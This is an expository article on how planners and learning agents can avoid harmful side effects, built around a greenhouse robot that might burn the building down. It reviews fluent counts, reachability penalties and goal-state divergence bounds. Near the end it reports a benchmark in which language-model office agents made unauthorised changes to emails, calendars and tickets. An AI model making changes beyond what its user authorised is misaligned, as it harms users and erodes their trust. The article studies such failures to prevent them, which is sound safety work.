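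Drivers had presumably also expected the app to have common sense, since few people would think to tell it to avoid fire. They may have had no way to tell it. Nine years later, *Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (2026) found that the existing navigation platforms it evaluated still didn't let users enter areas to avoid.

A police spokesperson told Jalopnik that the department knew of no specific case in which an app had led a driver to the fire, and that it had issued its warning as a precaution. Another officer told CNET, in an article republished by CBS News (2017), that the police were not telling people to stop using the apps, only to use them with caution near the fires. The role of the empty streets is also uncertain. City councilmember Paul Koretz stated it as fact in Koretz (2017), a council motion asking city departments to report on their work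 with app developers. KPCC called it only a possibility, and the companies keep their routing algorithms secret. In July 2018, the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) wrote that the motion was still pending in committee.

Missing map data also causes problems outside emergencies. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected news reports of 158 catastrophic incidents involving navigation devices and apps. Missing information about roads, such as their surface or current condition, contributed to over 24% of them. The share among all incidents could be quite different, because the sample includes only those that journalists found newsworthy.

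### Robotaxis and flooded roads

Waymo's 2026 recall of 3,791 self-driving taxis shows how the same checks can rule out an explanation. On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The floodwater swept the car away in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

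The car had detected the water, so its software could evidently represent the hazard. The software may have wrongly predicted that driving slowly would be safe, which would be an error in its model of the action's effects. It may instead have predicted the danger correctly but given it too little weight against finishing the trip. Waymo left the section on the cause blank in its recall report, and the report doesn't describe what the car's planner optimises, so we can't tell whether minimising time or distance played a part. Waymo's interim fix didn't depend on knowing the cause. The company changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, and in May it was still developing a permanent remedy.

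## Measuring what a plan changes and planning to change less

If the model predicts the fire, a planner can compare a plan's final state with its initial state and look for a plan that changes less. The user then doesn't have to list everything the robot should leave alone. Klassen and colleagues describe this as a conservative approach for a robot that cannot tell which changes people would mind.

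### Counting changed fluents

Their simplest measure counts a plan's side effects, which they call fluent side effects because each one is a changed fluent. The pail plan has one, *pail out*. The hose plan has four: *hose out*, *floor wet*, *lamp broken* and *fire*. A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects. A robot that chose such a plan in the greenhouse would use the pail. The count doesn't include action costs, so the robot would fetch the pail even if that cost 500 instead of 5, unless somebody also limited the extra cost.

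Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, call a side effect necessary if it occurs in every plan that reaches the goal. The greenhouse has no necessary side effects, because the robot can avoid *pail out* by using the hose and the other four by using the pail. Without the pail, all four effects of the hose plan become necessary, including the fire. Klassen and McIlraith suggest that a robot that finds an unsafe necessary side effect should perhaps not pursue the task. Many planners could check for necessary side effects with little modification, because they already look for conditions that must hold at some point in every plan and use them to guide the search.

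A planner that minimises the number of side effects can also choose the plan that burns down the greenhouse. Suppose the robot has to move four pots to reach the plants with the pail, and the model has a separate fluent for each moved pot. The pail plan now has five side effects. The hose reaches over the pots, so the hose plan still has four, and the planner chooses it despite the fire.

The result also depends on how finely the modeller divides the same greenhouse into fluents. With a single fluent for "some pots have moved", the pail plan has only two side effects and wins again. If each of thirty burnt plants has its own fluent, the hose plan has 34 side effects and loses by a wide margin.

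### Weights and who sets them

Klassen and colleagues point out that a modeller could give some fluents, such as one for a broken vase, more weight than others. The planner would then minimise the total weight of the changed fluents. If *fire* has weight *w* and every other fluent has weight 1, the hose plan scores 3 + *w* and the pail plan with the moved pots scores 5, so any *w* above 2 saves the greenhouse. If the robot had to move a hundred pots, however, *w* would have to exceed 98. A modeller who thinks no number of moved pots could justify a fire has to give *fire* more weight than all the harmless changes together.

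The researchers don't say who should set the weights. The greenhouse user could sensibly set the one for *fire*, because they only need to know that they don't want a fire, not that the robot can use a hose or that water can break a lamp. This is an advantage over asking users to predict what might go wrong. But users probably wouldn't want to go through hundreds of fluents, so a manufacturer would have to supply defaults. Defaults could work well for fires and injuries, which are bad almost everywhere. They would work less well for a wet floor, which hardly matters in a greenhouse but could ruin books in a library.

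### Counting what other people can no longer do

Klassen and colleagues also propose measures that don't require anyone to judge each fluent. They treat a side effect as negative if it stops someone else from doing something they could have done before. A plan has a goal side effect on a person, animal or robot if that agent could reach a goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. The planner scores a plan by taking a list of agents and their possible goals and adding up the weights of the goals that can no longer be reached because of the plan.

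A policy specifies what an agent does in each state, like a person's usual routine. A plan has a policy side effect if the routine would have reached the goal before the plan but no longer does, even if the agent could still get there another way. Every goal side effect is therefore also a policy side effect for any routine that used to work, but some policy side effects are not goal side effects.

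The researchers illustrate both measures with a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon. The truck has to drive to a factory, and it leaves oil on every map square it touches. The animals cannot enter an oily square. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. All weights are 1 in the scores below. The last plan comes from Klassen and McIlraith's earlier report.

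| The truck's plan | Goals blocked | Usual routes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the factory | 3 | 3 |
| Clean three squares so that the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new route | 1 | 2 |
| Clean three squares so that the beaver can reach both the tree and the wood | 1 | 1 |

Cleaning four squares would have kept all three goals within reach. With only three squares cleaned, the two cleaning plans tie on the goal score, although the first leaves something for each animal and the second leaves nothing for the raccoon. The policy score is better for the second plan. Both scores add up losses without regard to how they are distributed among individuals, so a designer who cares about the distribution has to build it into the weights or use another measure.

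Suppose a gardener may want to harvest the plants, which is impossible after a fire, and a colleague may want to raise seedlings under the lamp, which requires an intact lamp. The hose plan prevents both, so its goal score is 2. The pail plan scores 0 even if the robot moves the four pots, because both people can still meet their goals. If the gardener's routine is to pick from each pot in its usual place, moving the pots breaks that routine, and the pail plan has a policy score of 1. The hose plan has a policy score of 2. The pail plan therefore scores lower on both measures, although the plain count favored the hose plan, which causes a fire.

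These measures need more information than the count does, because somebody has to list who else uses the greenhouse, what they might want and what they can do. If the list contains only a technician who reads a meter outside, both plans score 0 and the fire doesn't affect the score. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot that protects the listed goals could cause additional disruption that blocks unlisted ones.

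The weights can represent how likely each goal is to come next. The score is then the probability that the plan blocks whatever the next person wants to do. This suits everyday tasks, but it gives almost no weight to rare, vital ones. For example, leaving a pail in front of the emergency exit would barely affect a robot's score, because people rarely need that exit. Klassen and colleagues also allow weights that represent importance, which would handle this case better.

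Neither score counts delays. If the robot moves the pots to the far end of the building and the harvest takes three times as long, the gardener can still complete it, so the goal score stays at 0. The researchers mention a variant that would count such losses of quality but don't develop it.

### Turning the measures into action costs

An ordinary least-cost planner can minimise all these scores if somebody first translates the planning problem into a new one. Researchers call such a translation a compilation. For the count of changed fluents, it works as follows:

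1. Every original action now costs 0.
2. A new action, "end", becomes available when the goal is true. After it, the robot can take no more real actions.
3. Each fluent outside the goal gets two bookkeeping actions. One is free and is possible only if the fluent has its original value. The other costs 1 and is possible only if the fluent has changed.
4. The new goal requires the planner to have ended the task and checked off every fluent.

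The greenhouse has five fluents outside the goal. After the pail plan, the planner checks off four of them at zero cost and adds 1 for the change in *pail out*, so the total cost is 1. After the hose plan, it adds 1 for each of four changes and checks off only *pail out* at zero cost, so the total is 4. The same program that chose the hose in the original problem now chooses the pail. To give a change in *fire* more weight, the modeller sets its cost to 100 instead of 1.

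The translation enlarges the greenhouse problem from 6 fluents and 4 actions to 12 fluents and 15 actions. The planner could check off the five fluents in 120 different orders, all with the same result, so the researchers fix one order in advance to avoid wasted search.

For policy side effects, a plan is penalized only if another agent's routine no longer works. The translation checks this by working backwards from that agent's goal. Suppose the gardener's routine is to walk to the plants and pick them. To pick them, the gardener must be beside the plants, and the plants must not have burnt. Before the walk, it is enough that the path is clear and the plants have not burnt. If the state after the robot's plan meets the conditions for any remaining part of the routine, there is no penalty.

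Goal side effects need the most elaborate version, because the planner has to find out whether the other agents could reach their goals at all. After the robot's part of the plan, a special action saves a copy of the state. The planner then looks for a way for the gardener to harvest. If it finds one, the check adds nothing to the plan's cost, and otherwise it adds the weight of that goal. The planner then restores the saved state and does the same for the colleague's seedlings. The robot carries out only the actions before the copy, because the later ones only test whether the others could reach their goals. Klassen and colleagues proved that the least-cost plans for each translated problem begin with exactly the plans that minimise the corresponding side effects.

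### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the three translations on 12 problems. One was the truck and the animals. The others were adapted from competition domains in which aircraft carry passengers, robots paint floor tiles, or hoists move crates. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, explain that they turned each aircraft, painting robot and hoist into a separate agent. They chose these domains because the agents could seriously get in each other's way. A painting robot, for example, cannot stand on a tile that another robot has painted. All weights were 1. These are five of the results:

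| Problem | Fluents changed: ordinary / fluent-preserving plan | Goals blocked: ordinary / fluent-preserving / goal-preserving plan | Planning time in seconds, same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and animals | 17 / 13 | 3 / 3 / 1 | 0.5 / 20.2 / 38.0 |
| Aircraft, problem A | 7 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 10.6 / 23.3 |
| Floor painting, problem A | 6 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0.5 / 16.9 / 56.4 |
| Crates, problem C | 14 / 10 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 7.0 / 16.2 |
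| Crates, problem C with objects tripled | 14 / 10 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 0.4 / 163.5 / 53.7 |

The floor-painting problem is a real counterpart to the moved pots. The fluent-preserving plan changed four fewer fluents than the ordinary plan, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. In the truck problem, changing fewer fluents didn't help the animals.

The goal-preserving plans blocked one goal in the truck problem and none in the other 11 problems. This is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the ordinary plans had blocked goals in only five problems, and three of those were the same crate problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. The policy-preserving plans interfered with fewer routines than the ordinary plans in eight problems and with just as many in the other four. Klassen and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions about quality, since so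 much depends on the domain.

The running times are a more serious obstacle. Ordinary planning took about half a second on every problem, and avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long. Much of the extra work had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers added two copies of every crate-world object that wasn't an agent, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but fluent-preserving planning rose from 7 seconds to 163.5. The time for the translation itself rose from 0.9 seconds to 49.8. This matters because a real greenhouse is full of objects that have nothing to do with watering. The researchers' program wrote out every possible action in full before translating, and they expect a more efficient program could save some of this time.

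Their method covers only what others can do immediately after the robot finishes, and assumes that they wait until then to act. It also cannot account for damage that the model has no fluent to represent, such as the fire in the greenhouse model with four fluents.

### Harm that is gone by the end

Comparing only the first and last states misses anything the robot causes and then undoes. Klassen and McIlraith give the example of a robot that leaves the front door open while it goes shopping, then closes and locks it on returning. The door is locked in the final state, but anyone could have walked in while the robot was out.

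The same could happen with the fire. Suppose the robot has an extra action that puts out fires, and the model has no fluent for burnt plants. The robot could take the hose, spray the plants, start a fire and put it out. The final state would then contain only three side effects (*hose out*, *floor wet* and *lamp broken*), again fewer than the five in the pail plan with the moved pots.

Klassen and McIlraith propose adding up the side effects in every state the plan passes through. In the original greenhouse, the pail plan has one side effect after each of its two actions, for a total of 2. The hose plan has one after the robot takes the hose and four after it sprays, for a total of 5. They define this measure but leave computing plans with it to future work.

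The sum also has a drawback, because it grows with the number of actions. If a modeller splits careful pouring into five small steps, the pail is out after each of six actions and the pail plan scores 6. The hose plan still scores 5, so the planner chooses it despite the fire. Weighting each state by how long it lasts would stop the score from depending on how the modeller divides up the actions, but slow, careful work would still score worse than quick damage. For something like a fire, checking whether it ever occurs is safer. Klassen and McIlraith's definition of a within-plan side effect does this by including any change outside the goal that appears in at least one state along the way.

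### Earlier measures for learning agents

Klassen and colleagues took their inspiration from research on reinforcement learning. An obvious safeguard there is to reward an agent for being able to return to its starting state, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that such a reward treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike, since both are irreversible. Relative reachability, a measure from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalises an agent according to how many states it can no longer reach:

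*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

Here *S* is the set of all states, *s* is the current state and *s*′ is a baseline for comparison, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*, and in the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 otherwise. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes attainable utility preservation, which replaces the states with a set of other reward functions and penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could do on them. Even randomly generated reward functions worked in small grid worlds, and in one test five were enough. The future-task method in the 2020 paper gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete tasks that somebody might assign later.

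Relative reachability does poorly in the greenhouse because it penalizes the hose plan only slightly more than the pail plan. At the start, the robot can reach eight of the 64 states. It can still reach three after the pail plan and two after the hose plan, so the penalties are 5/64 and 6/64. If pouring also permanently moves the four pots, the penalties are equal. The measure counts only what the robot itself can still do, and this robot has no action that requires unburnt plants. Klassen and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. *Be Considerate* (2021) brings their concern for other agents back to reinforcement learning.

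The choice of baseline causes problems when the world changes by itself. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that tries to preserve the starting state takes the sushi away, because eating it is irreversible. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but can create another. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken anyway. The 2018 paper therefore compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The 2020 paper argues that this can miss delayed harm. If an agent has opened a door and wind will now break a vase inside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the comparison gives the agent no reason to go back and close the door. The disagreement continues, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on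 Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) again uses the 2018 paper's step-by-step comparison. Classical planning avoids the issue by assuming that only the robot changes anything, which is false in a greenhouse where a gardener also works.

In the 2020 experiments, agents with the future-task reward and a do-nothing baseline caused no side effects and left the sushi alone whenever the researchers could compute the reward exactly. On the largest puzzle, the exact method ran out of memory. Agents with an approximate version caused about one side effect per attempt there, compared with three for agents without any such reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in much larger simulated worlds and found that a single random reward function was enough to avoid many side effects.

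### Work since 2025

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (2025) returns to simply counting changes. It offers new translations that penalize a planner for the number of changes between the initial and final states. This may be useful where all changes matter about equally, but it doesn't solve the problem of the moved pots.

*Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) addresses delays, which goal side effects leave out. Each robot chose the plan that minimized the plan's own cost plus the expected cost of every robot's next task. In a simulated restaurant, a cleaning robot working alone moved a dirty bowl to the nearest counter. When it shared the kitchen with a cook and a server, it washed the bowl and left it at the sink, where both could use it. Over sequences of 30 tasks, the average cost per task fell about 20%, from 377 seconds with ordinary planning to 299. Most of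 this saving came from looking ahead at all, since the average was less than 7% below that of robots that considered only their own future tasks.

Talukder and colleagues trained a neural network for each robot to estimate the future costs. In a test with shorter sequences, planning took 17 to 31 seconds per task with these networks, more than 150 seconds with exact calculation, and a tenth of a second with ordinary planning. The method of Klassen and colleagues seems able to handle more than one given future goal per agent, since the beaver has two, although Talukder and colleagues say it handles only one. A clearer difference is that the method of Talukder and colleagues measures how much harder later tasks become. This works well in a restaurant, where a stuck robot could get help from an idle one at a fixed cost of 100 seconds. In the greenhouse, no helper can restore burnt plants, so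 somebody would have to decide what cost to assign to an impossible harvest.

People can also lose influence while every state remains reachable. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied simulated assistants that learned to help one user while a bystander pursued their own goals. It measured how strongly the bystander's actions affected later events, and compared this with the bystander's influence alongside a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated grid worlds. Reachability measures can miss this loss, because a door may still open but only when the assistant chooses. The bystanders followed fixed behaviour and could not adapt to the assistant, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would lose influence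 in practice. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses the question that the raccoon raises, and draws on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to combine different people's options into one objective.

For software agents built on language models, researchers have begun to count changes that the user didn't authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces 201 office tasks, each with a list of permitted changes to emails, calendars and support tickets. Any other change counts as collateral damage, even if the agent later undoes it. Across 11 models, unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that achieved the goal. Ambiguous requests inflate the second figure, because the agent should have asked a question but the test counted the goal as achieved whatever happened. On clear requests, that figure was 4.1%.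 *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls achieving the goal while causing harm "harmful success" and warns that the completed task may reassure users, so that they don't notice the damage.

A list of permitted changes is easier to write for a calendar than for a greenhouse, where almost every action wets, moves or warms something. The office test also does not measure severity. Under it, moving a pot without permission and starting a fire would both count only as exceeding the robot's authority.

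## Comparing the robot's final state with the one the user expected

Counting changed fluents penalises the pail plan for leaving the pail beside the plants, although the user expected exactly that. Goal state divergence (GSD) compares the robot's final state with the final state the user had in mind instead. Sikes and colleagues define it as the symmetric difference of the two states, meaning the fluents that are true in one and false in the other. If *r* is the robot's final state and *u* is the one the user expected, then

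GSD = *r* Δ *u* = (*r* \ *u*) ∪ (*u* \ *r*)

The set *r* \ *u* contains the fluents that are true only in the robot's final state, and *u* \ *r* contains those that are true only in the state the user expected. The user's model of the greenhouse lacks the hose actions, so the user expects the final state {*watered*, *pail out*}. The robot can end with watered plants in four ways, and each differs from this state differently.

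| Robot's plan | Cost | Fluents that differ from the expected state | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the hose, spray | 3 | *pail out*, *hose out*, *floor wet*, *lamp broken*, *fire* | 5 |
| Take the hose, fetch the pail, spray | 8 | *hose out*, *floor wet*, *lamp broken*, *fire* | 4 |
| Fetch the pail, pour | 9 | none | 0 |
| Fetch the pail, take the hose, pour | 10 | *hose out* | 1 |

The hose plan's final state matches the one the user expected only on *watered*. The pail plan has a divergence of 0, even though it has a side effect.

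Both final states are predictions, one made by running the user's plan in the user's model and the other by running the robot's plan in the robot's model, so an engineer can compare them before the robot moves. The set of differing fluents is more useful than the number of them, because a user who reads "lamp broken, fire" knows at once what is wrong.

The comparison covers only final states, so it misses a fire that the robot starts and then puts out. Sikes and colleagues suggest adding fluents that record what happened during the plan. In the greenhouse, spraying could also set a fluent *there has been a fire* to true. If no action can delete that fluent, it will stay true after the robot puts out the flames and will count as a difference.

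### Bounds for when nobody knows the user's plan

Calculating the divergence exactly requires both plans. An engineer can get the robot's plan from the planner, but the user's plan is in the user's head. Even complete knowledge of the user's model may not identify that plan, because several plans in the model may reach the goal and the user could have any of them in mind. Knowing the user's plan would not guarantee a divergence of 0, since the robot may be unable to carry it out.

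Sikes and colleagues therefore put bounds on the size of the divergence. The upper bound, GD↑, is the largest divergence between any plan in the user's model and any plan in the robot's model. The lower bound, GD↓, is the smallest:

GD↑ = max |GSD(π*ᵤ*, π*ᵣ*)|  and  GD↓ = min |GSD(π*ᵤ*, π*ᵣ*)|

Here π*ᵤ* ranges over all plans in the user's model and π*ᵣ* over all plans in the robot's. In the greenhouse example, every plan in the user's model ends in the same state, so the table contains every possible value. The upper bound is 5 and the lower bound is 0.

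A lower bound of 0 is weak evidence of safety, because it means only that the robot could end in the state the user expects. In the greenhouse example, the lower bound is 0, but the planner returns the plan that burns the greenhouse down.

An upper bound of 0 guarantees that the robot's final state will match the one the user expected, but few problems have such a bound. Every plan in the user's model and every plan in the robot's model must end in the same state, which rules out any problem where the robot can leave a pail in two different places. The bound can be above 0 even when the user knows everything about the robot. If the greenhouse user's model were identical to the robot's, the upper bound would still be 5, because the user might expect the pail plan while the robot carries out the hose plan.

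The bounds over all plans also ignore costs, so moving the hose farther away leaves the upper bound at 5. Sikes and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds cover plans nobody would expect or carry out, and that a designer who relies on these bounds may change the environment more than necessary.

Restricting both models to least-cost plans makes the bounds tighter. The user's least-cost plan is the pail plan, at cost 9, and the robot's is the hose plan, at cost 3. Only one pair of plans is left, so both bounds are 5 and the divergence is known exactly. The restricted bounds do respond to the position of the hose:

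| Cost of taking the hose | Robot's least-cost plan | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hose | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | hose or pail, both at 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | pail | 0 | 0 |

The middle row shows why a designer should not aim for a tie. The tighter least-cost bounds hold only if the robot follows a least-cost plan and the costs in its model are right, so it makes sense to calculate the bounds over all plans as well. If the least-cost upper bound is 0 and the upper bound over all plans is 5, safety depends on the costs.

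Sikes makes a mistake at this point in the thesis, by giving the gap between the bounds as an estimate of the divergence:

GSD ≈ GD↑ − GD↓

Over all plans, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is 5 − 0 = 5, which happens to match the hose plan's divergence. Over least-cost plans, the gap is 5 − 5 = 0, although the robot's final state differs from the expected one on five fluents and the greenhouse is on fire. The gap measures how uncertain the divergence is, not how large it is. This fits Sikes's own explanation, which compares the gap to a confidence interval, with a smaller gap meaning a more confident estimate. The preprint correctly describes the divergence with both bounds and the gap between them.

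### A user who usually expects cheap plans

Assuming that the user expects a least-cost plan is convenient but strict. People misjudge costs, and they may picture a slightly longer way of doing the task. In an appendix to the thesis, Sikes relaxes the assumption with the noisily rational model, which is common in research on how people interact with AI. It gives every plan some probability and makes cheaper plans more likely:

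P(π) ∝ *e*^(−β*c*(π))

Here *c*(π) is the cost of the plan and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every plan is equally likely, whatever it costs. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the least-cost plans. (The thesis prints ε instead of *e* as the base. Since ε also stands for a probability threshold below 1, the printed formula would make the most expensive plans the most likely.)

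In the original greenhouse example, the user's model has only one possible final state, so the example cannot illustrate this. Suppose both models also include a watering can, watering with it costs 11, and a new fluent, *can out*, records its use. Ignoring plans with pointless actions, the user now expects either the pail plan at cost 9 or the can plan at cost 11. The pail plan is *e*^(2β) times as likely as the can plan. Their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12 when β = 1, and about 0.55 and 0.45 when β = 0.1.

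Sikes then drops every plan whose probability is below the threshold ε. Because probability falls as cost rises, this sets a maximum cost for the user's plans. With a threshold of 0.2, the maximum is about 10.5 if β = 1, which rules out using the can, and about 19 if β = 0.1, which allows it. Sikes still restricts the robot to least-cost plans.

If the hose is far enough away that the robot uses the pail, the upper bound depends on β. Both bounds are 0 when β = 1, but the upper bound rises to 2 when β = 0.1, because a user who pictured the can would be wrong about both *pail out* and *can out*. If the hose is close, the divergence is 5 whichever tool the user had in mind, so one can detect the problem without knowing β.

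The modeller has to choose β, and the right value depends on the units of cost. If the modeller switches from minutes to seconds without changing β, the user appears sixty times as sensitive to the same difference in time.

Applying the threshold to each plan separately can also go wrong. Suppose the user pictures the robot carrying the pail to the plants by one of twenty equally long routes. Each route has a probability of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 would exclude all of them, even though the user is certain to expect one. It would be safer to add up the probabilities of all plans that end in the same state and apply the threshold to the total.

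### Computing the bounds with an ordinary planner

The table lists every plan for the greenhouse, but a realistic problem has too many plans to list. Sikes and colleagues instead translate the two models into one planning problem, whose least-cost plan gives the bound. This translation is a compilation like those for counting side effects, except that it contains a plan for the user as well as one for the robot.

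The translated problem has two copies of every fluent. *Watered* becomes *watered for the user* and *watered for the robot*, and each model's actions change only that model's copies. Two more fluents control whose turn it is, and one fluent per pair records that the planner has compared the two copies. The greenhouse then has 6 + 6 + 2 + 6 = 20 fluents. A plan for the translated problem has five stages:

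1. Only the user's actions are available. The planner works out a way of watering the plants in the user's model, by fetching the pail and pouring.
2. Once the user's copy of the goal is true, a free action ends the user's turn and starts the robot's.
3. The planner works out a way of watering the plants in the robot's model, either with the pail or with the hose.
4. Once the robot's copy of the goal is true, another free action ends the robot's turn. Neither final state can change any more.
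5. The planner compares the copies of each fluent. If both are true or both are false, it has to use an agreement action. If only one is true, it has to use a disagreement action.

The goal of the translated problem is met when the plants are watered in both models and all six fluents have been compared. The user's turn doesn't have to come first. Sikes and colleagues point out that the planner could mix the two sets of actions freely, but would then have more possible orders to search.

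The costs assigned to the comparisons determine which bound the planner finds. Every action in the two models costs 1, whatever it cost originally. To find the upper bound, the modeller gives each disagreement a cost of 0 and each agreement a very high cost, so the least-cost plan contains as few agreements as possible. To find the lower bound, the modeller swaps these two costs. Sikes and colleagues set the high cost above 2^(|*F*ᵣ| + |*F*ᵤ|), where |*F*ᵣ| and |*F*ᵤ| are the numbers of fluents in the two models. For the greenhouse this is 2¹² = 4,096, so a cost of 4,097 is high enough.

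| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an agreement | 4,097 | 0 |
| Price of a disagreement | 0 | 4,097 |
| User's actions | fetch the pail, pour | fetch the pail, pour |
| Robot's actions | take the hose, spray | fetch the pail, pour |
| Agreements | 1 | 6 |
| Disagreements | 5 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 + 2 + 4,097 = 4,101 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The bound is the number of disagreement actions in the plan, not the plan's cost. The robot could also have used the pail in the upper-bound problem, but then all six fluents would have agreed and the plan would have cost 4 + 6 × 4,097 = 24,586.

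The penalty for each disagreement has to be high because the planner might otherwise return a wrong answer to save a few actions. Suppose the robot needed ten more actions to put its tools where the user expects them, and this would remove one disagreement. With a penalty of 3, the planner would leave the tools where they are, and the lower bound would be too high. With a penalty of 4,097, no number of useful actions can outweigh one disagreement.

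The formula sets the penalty higher than necessary. Each greenhouse model has 64 states, so a plan that never revisits a state has at most 63 actions. Two such plans have at most 126, so a penalty of 127 would be enough. The difference matters little here, but the penalty grows quickly with the number of fluents. The largest benchmark problem in the thesis has 95 fluents, which would give a penalty 58 digits long. Even the smaller penalty would have 29 digits, and a 64-bit computer's standard integers hold at most 20. Sikes and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by testing only whether the bounds were zero. For the upper bound, this means checking whether any pair of plans leads to at least one disagreement, which requires no penalties.

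When the comparison uses costs, the planner must also guarantee a least-cost plan. Without that guarantee, it might return the plan with cost 24,586 for the upper bound, and an engineer who counted that plan's disagreements would get 0. This kind of error always underestimates the upper bound, which is the dangerous direction.

### Swapped labels for the prices

An engineer who copies the compilation from the preprint or the thesis can get the same wrong answer for another reason. Both documents introduce P₁ as the cost of agreement and P₂ as the cost of disagreement, and their propositions use the labels this way. But their definitions of the comparison actions swap the two, giving disagreement actions the cost P₁ and agreement actions the cost P₂.

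A program that combines these definitions with the propositions swaps the two bounds. For the greenhouse, it gives an upper bound of 0 and a lower bound of 5. Anyone who calculates both will notice that this is impossible. But an engineer who wants a safety guarantee has a reason to calculate only the upper bound, and would conclude that a burning greenhouse perfectly matches the user's expectation. Sikes correctly explains in words that disagreement has a price of zero for the upper bound and a high price for the lower. Naming the two prices "agreement price" and "disagreement price" in the program removes the ambiguity.

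### Computing the least-cost bounds

The compilation above ignores the original action costs, so it can only find the bounds over all plans. To find the bounds over least-cost plans, Sikes sets the costs in three tiers. The user's actions cost the most, enough that savings in the other tiers can never offset a higher-cost user's plan. The robot's actions cost less, but each one costs more than all the comparisons combined. The comparisons cost the least, and for the upper bound an agreement costs 1 and a disagreement costs 0.

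In the greenhouse example, multiplying the robot's costs by 7 and the user's by 561 is enough. The user's pail plan then costs 9 × 561 = 5,049, the robot's hose plan costs 3 × 7 = 21, and the single agreement costs 1. The total is 5,071, and the plan contains five disagreements. If the robot used the pail, its plan would cost 63 instead of 21, and no outcome of the comparisons could offset that increase.

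The appendix requires only that the new action costs keep the order of the old ones. This isn't enough, because a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs. Suppose taking the hose costs 6. The hose plan then costs 6 + 2 = 8, less than the pail plan at 9. New costs of 14 for spraying, 21 for pouring, 28 for fetching the pail and 42 for taking the hose keep the original order. But the hose plan now costs 56 and the pail plan 49, so the planner would use the pail and the upper bound would be 0 instead of 5. Multiplying all of the robot's costs by the same number, and all of the user's by another, prevents this.

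The costs used to find the lower bound also need to be chosen carefully. Sikes suggests a disagreement cost above 2⁶ = 64, with the other costs much as before. If it were 65, the robot's hose plan would cost 21 + 5 × 65 = 346 including the comparisons, and the pail plan only 63. The planner would choose the pail plan, which isn't the robot's least-cost plan, and the lower bound would be 0 instead of 5. With a disagreement cost of 1, the hose plan costs only 26, so the planner chooses it and the lower bound is correct.

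### When the user's model is wrong or unknown

All these calculations start from the user's model, which Sikes assumes the robot has. Sikes defends this assumption by citing methods for learning such models and by arguing that classical planning models resemble the way people ordinarily think about actions and plans. Groups of people may also share a model, in which case a robot could learn it once and reuse it.

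Suppose an engineer wrongly assumes that the user in the greenhouse example knows everything the robot knows. The user's least-cost plan is then the hose plan, the expected final state includes a fire, and both least-cost bounds are 0. The planner would treat the fire as something the user wanted or at least foresaw. The upper bound over all plans would still be 5, so a warning would appear in this looser bound but not in the tighter one.

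A smaller mistake by the user can also lead the robot to choose the unsafe plan. A user might know about the hose but think that it only waters the plants and wets the floor. This user expects {*watered*, *hose out*, *floor wet*}. Neither plan can produce that state, because the hose can be used without causing a fire only in the user's model. The hose plan differs from it on two fluents, *lamp broken* and *fire*. The pail plan differs on three, because the pail is out, the hose isn't and the floor is dry. A robot that minimised its divergence from this user's expectation would therefore choose the hose plan and burn down the greenhouse.

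If nobody knows which model a user has, an engineer can calculate the upper bound for several plausible models and keep the largest. Tulli and colleagues similarly use a set of models the user might have when they look for implicit subgoals. Of the two users described here, one has never thought of the hose and the other thinks it harmless. Their least-cost upper bounds are 5 and 2, so the engineer would keep 5.

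### When the fire is missing from the model

The comparison also requires a model that includes the relevant fluents. In the smaller greenhouse model, which omits *lamp broken* and *fire*, the hose plan's final state differs from the expected one on *pail out*, *hose out* and *floor wet*. The divergence is 3, and none of these differences looks dangerous.

Still, the difference between the two states shows that the robot will use a tool the user didn't expect. A user who reads "hose out" might ask what the robot will do with the hose. Unexpected tools and places could be worth reporting even when harmless in themselves, because they show where the user has misunderstood the task.

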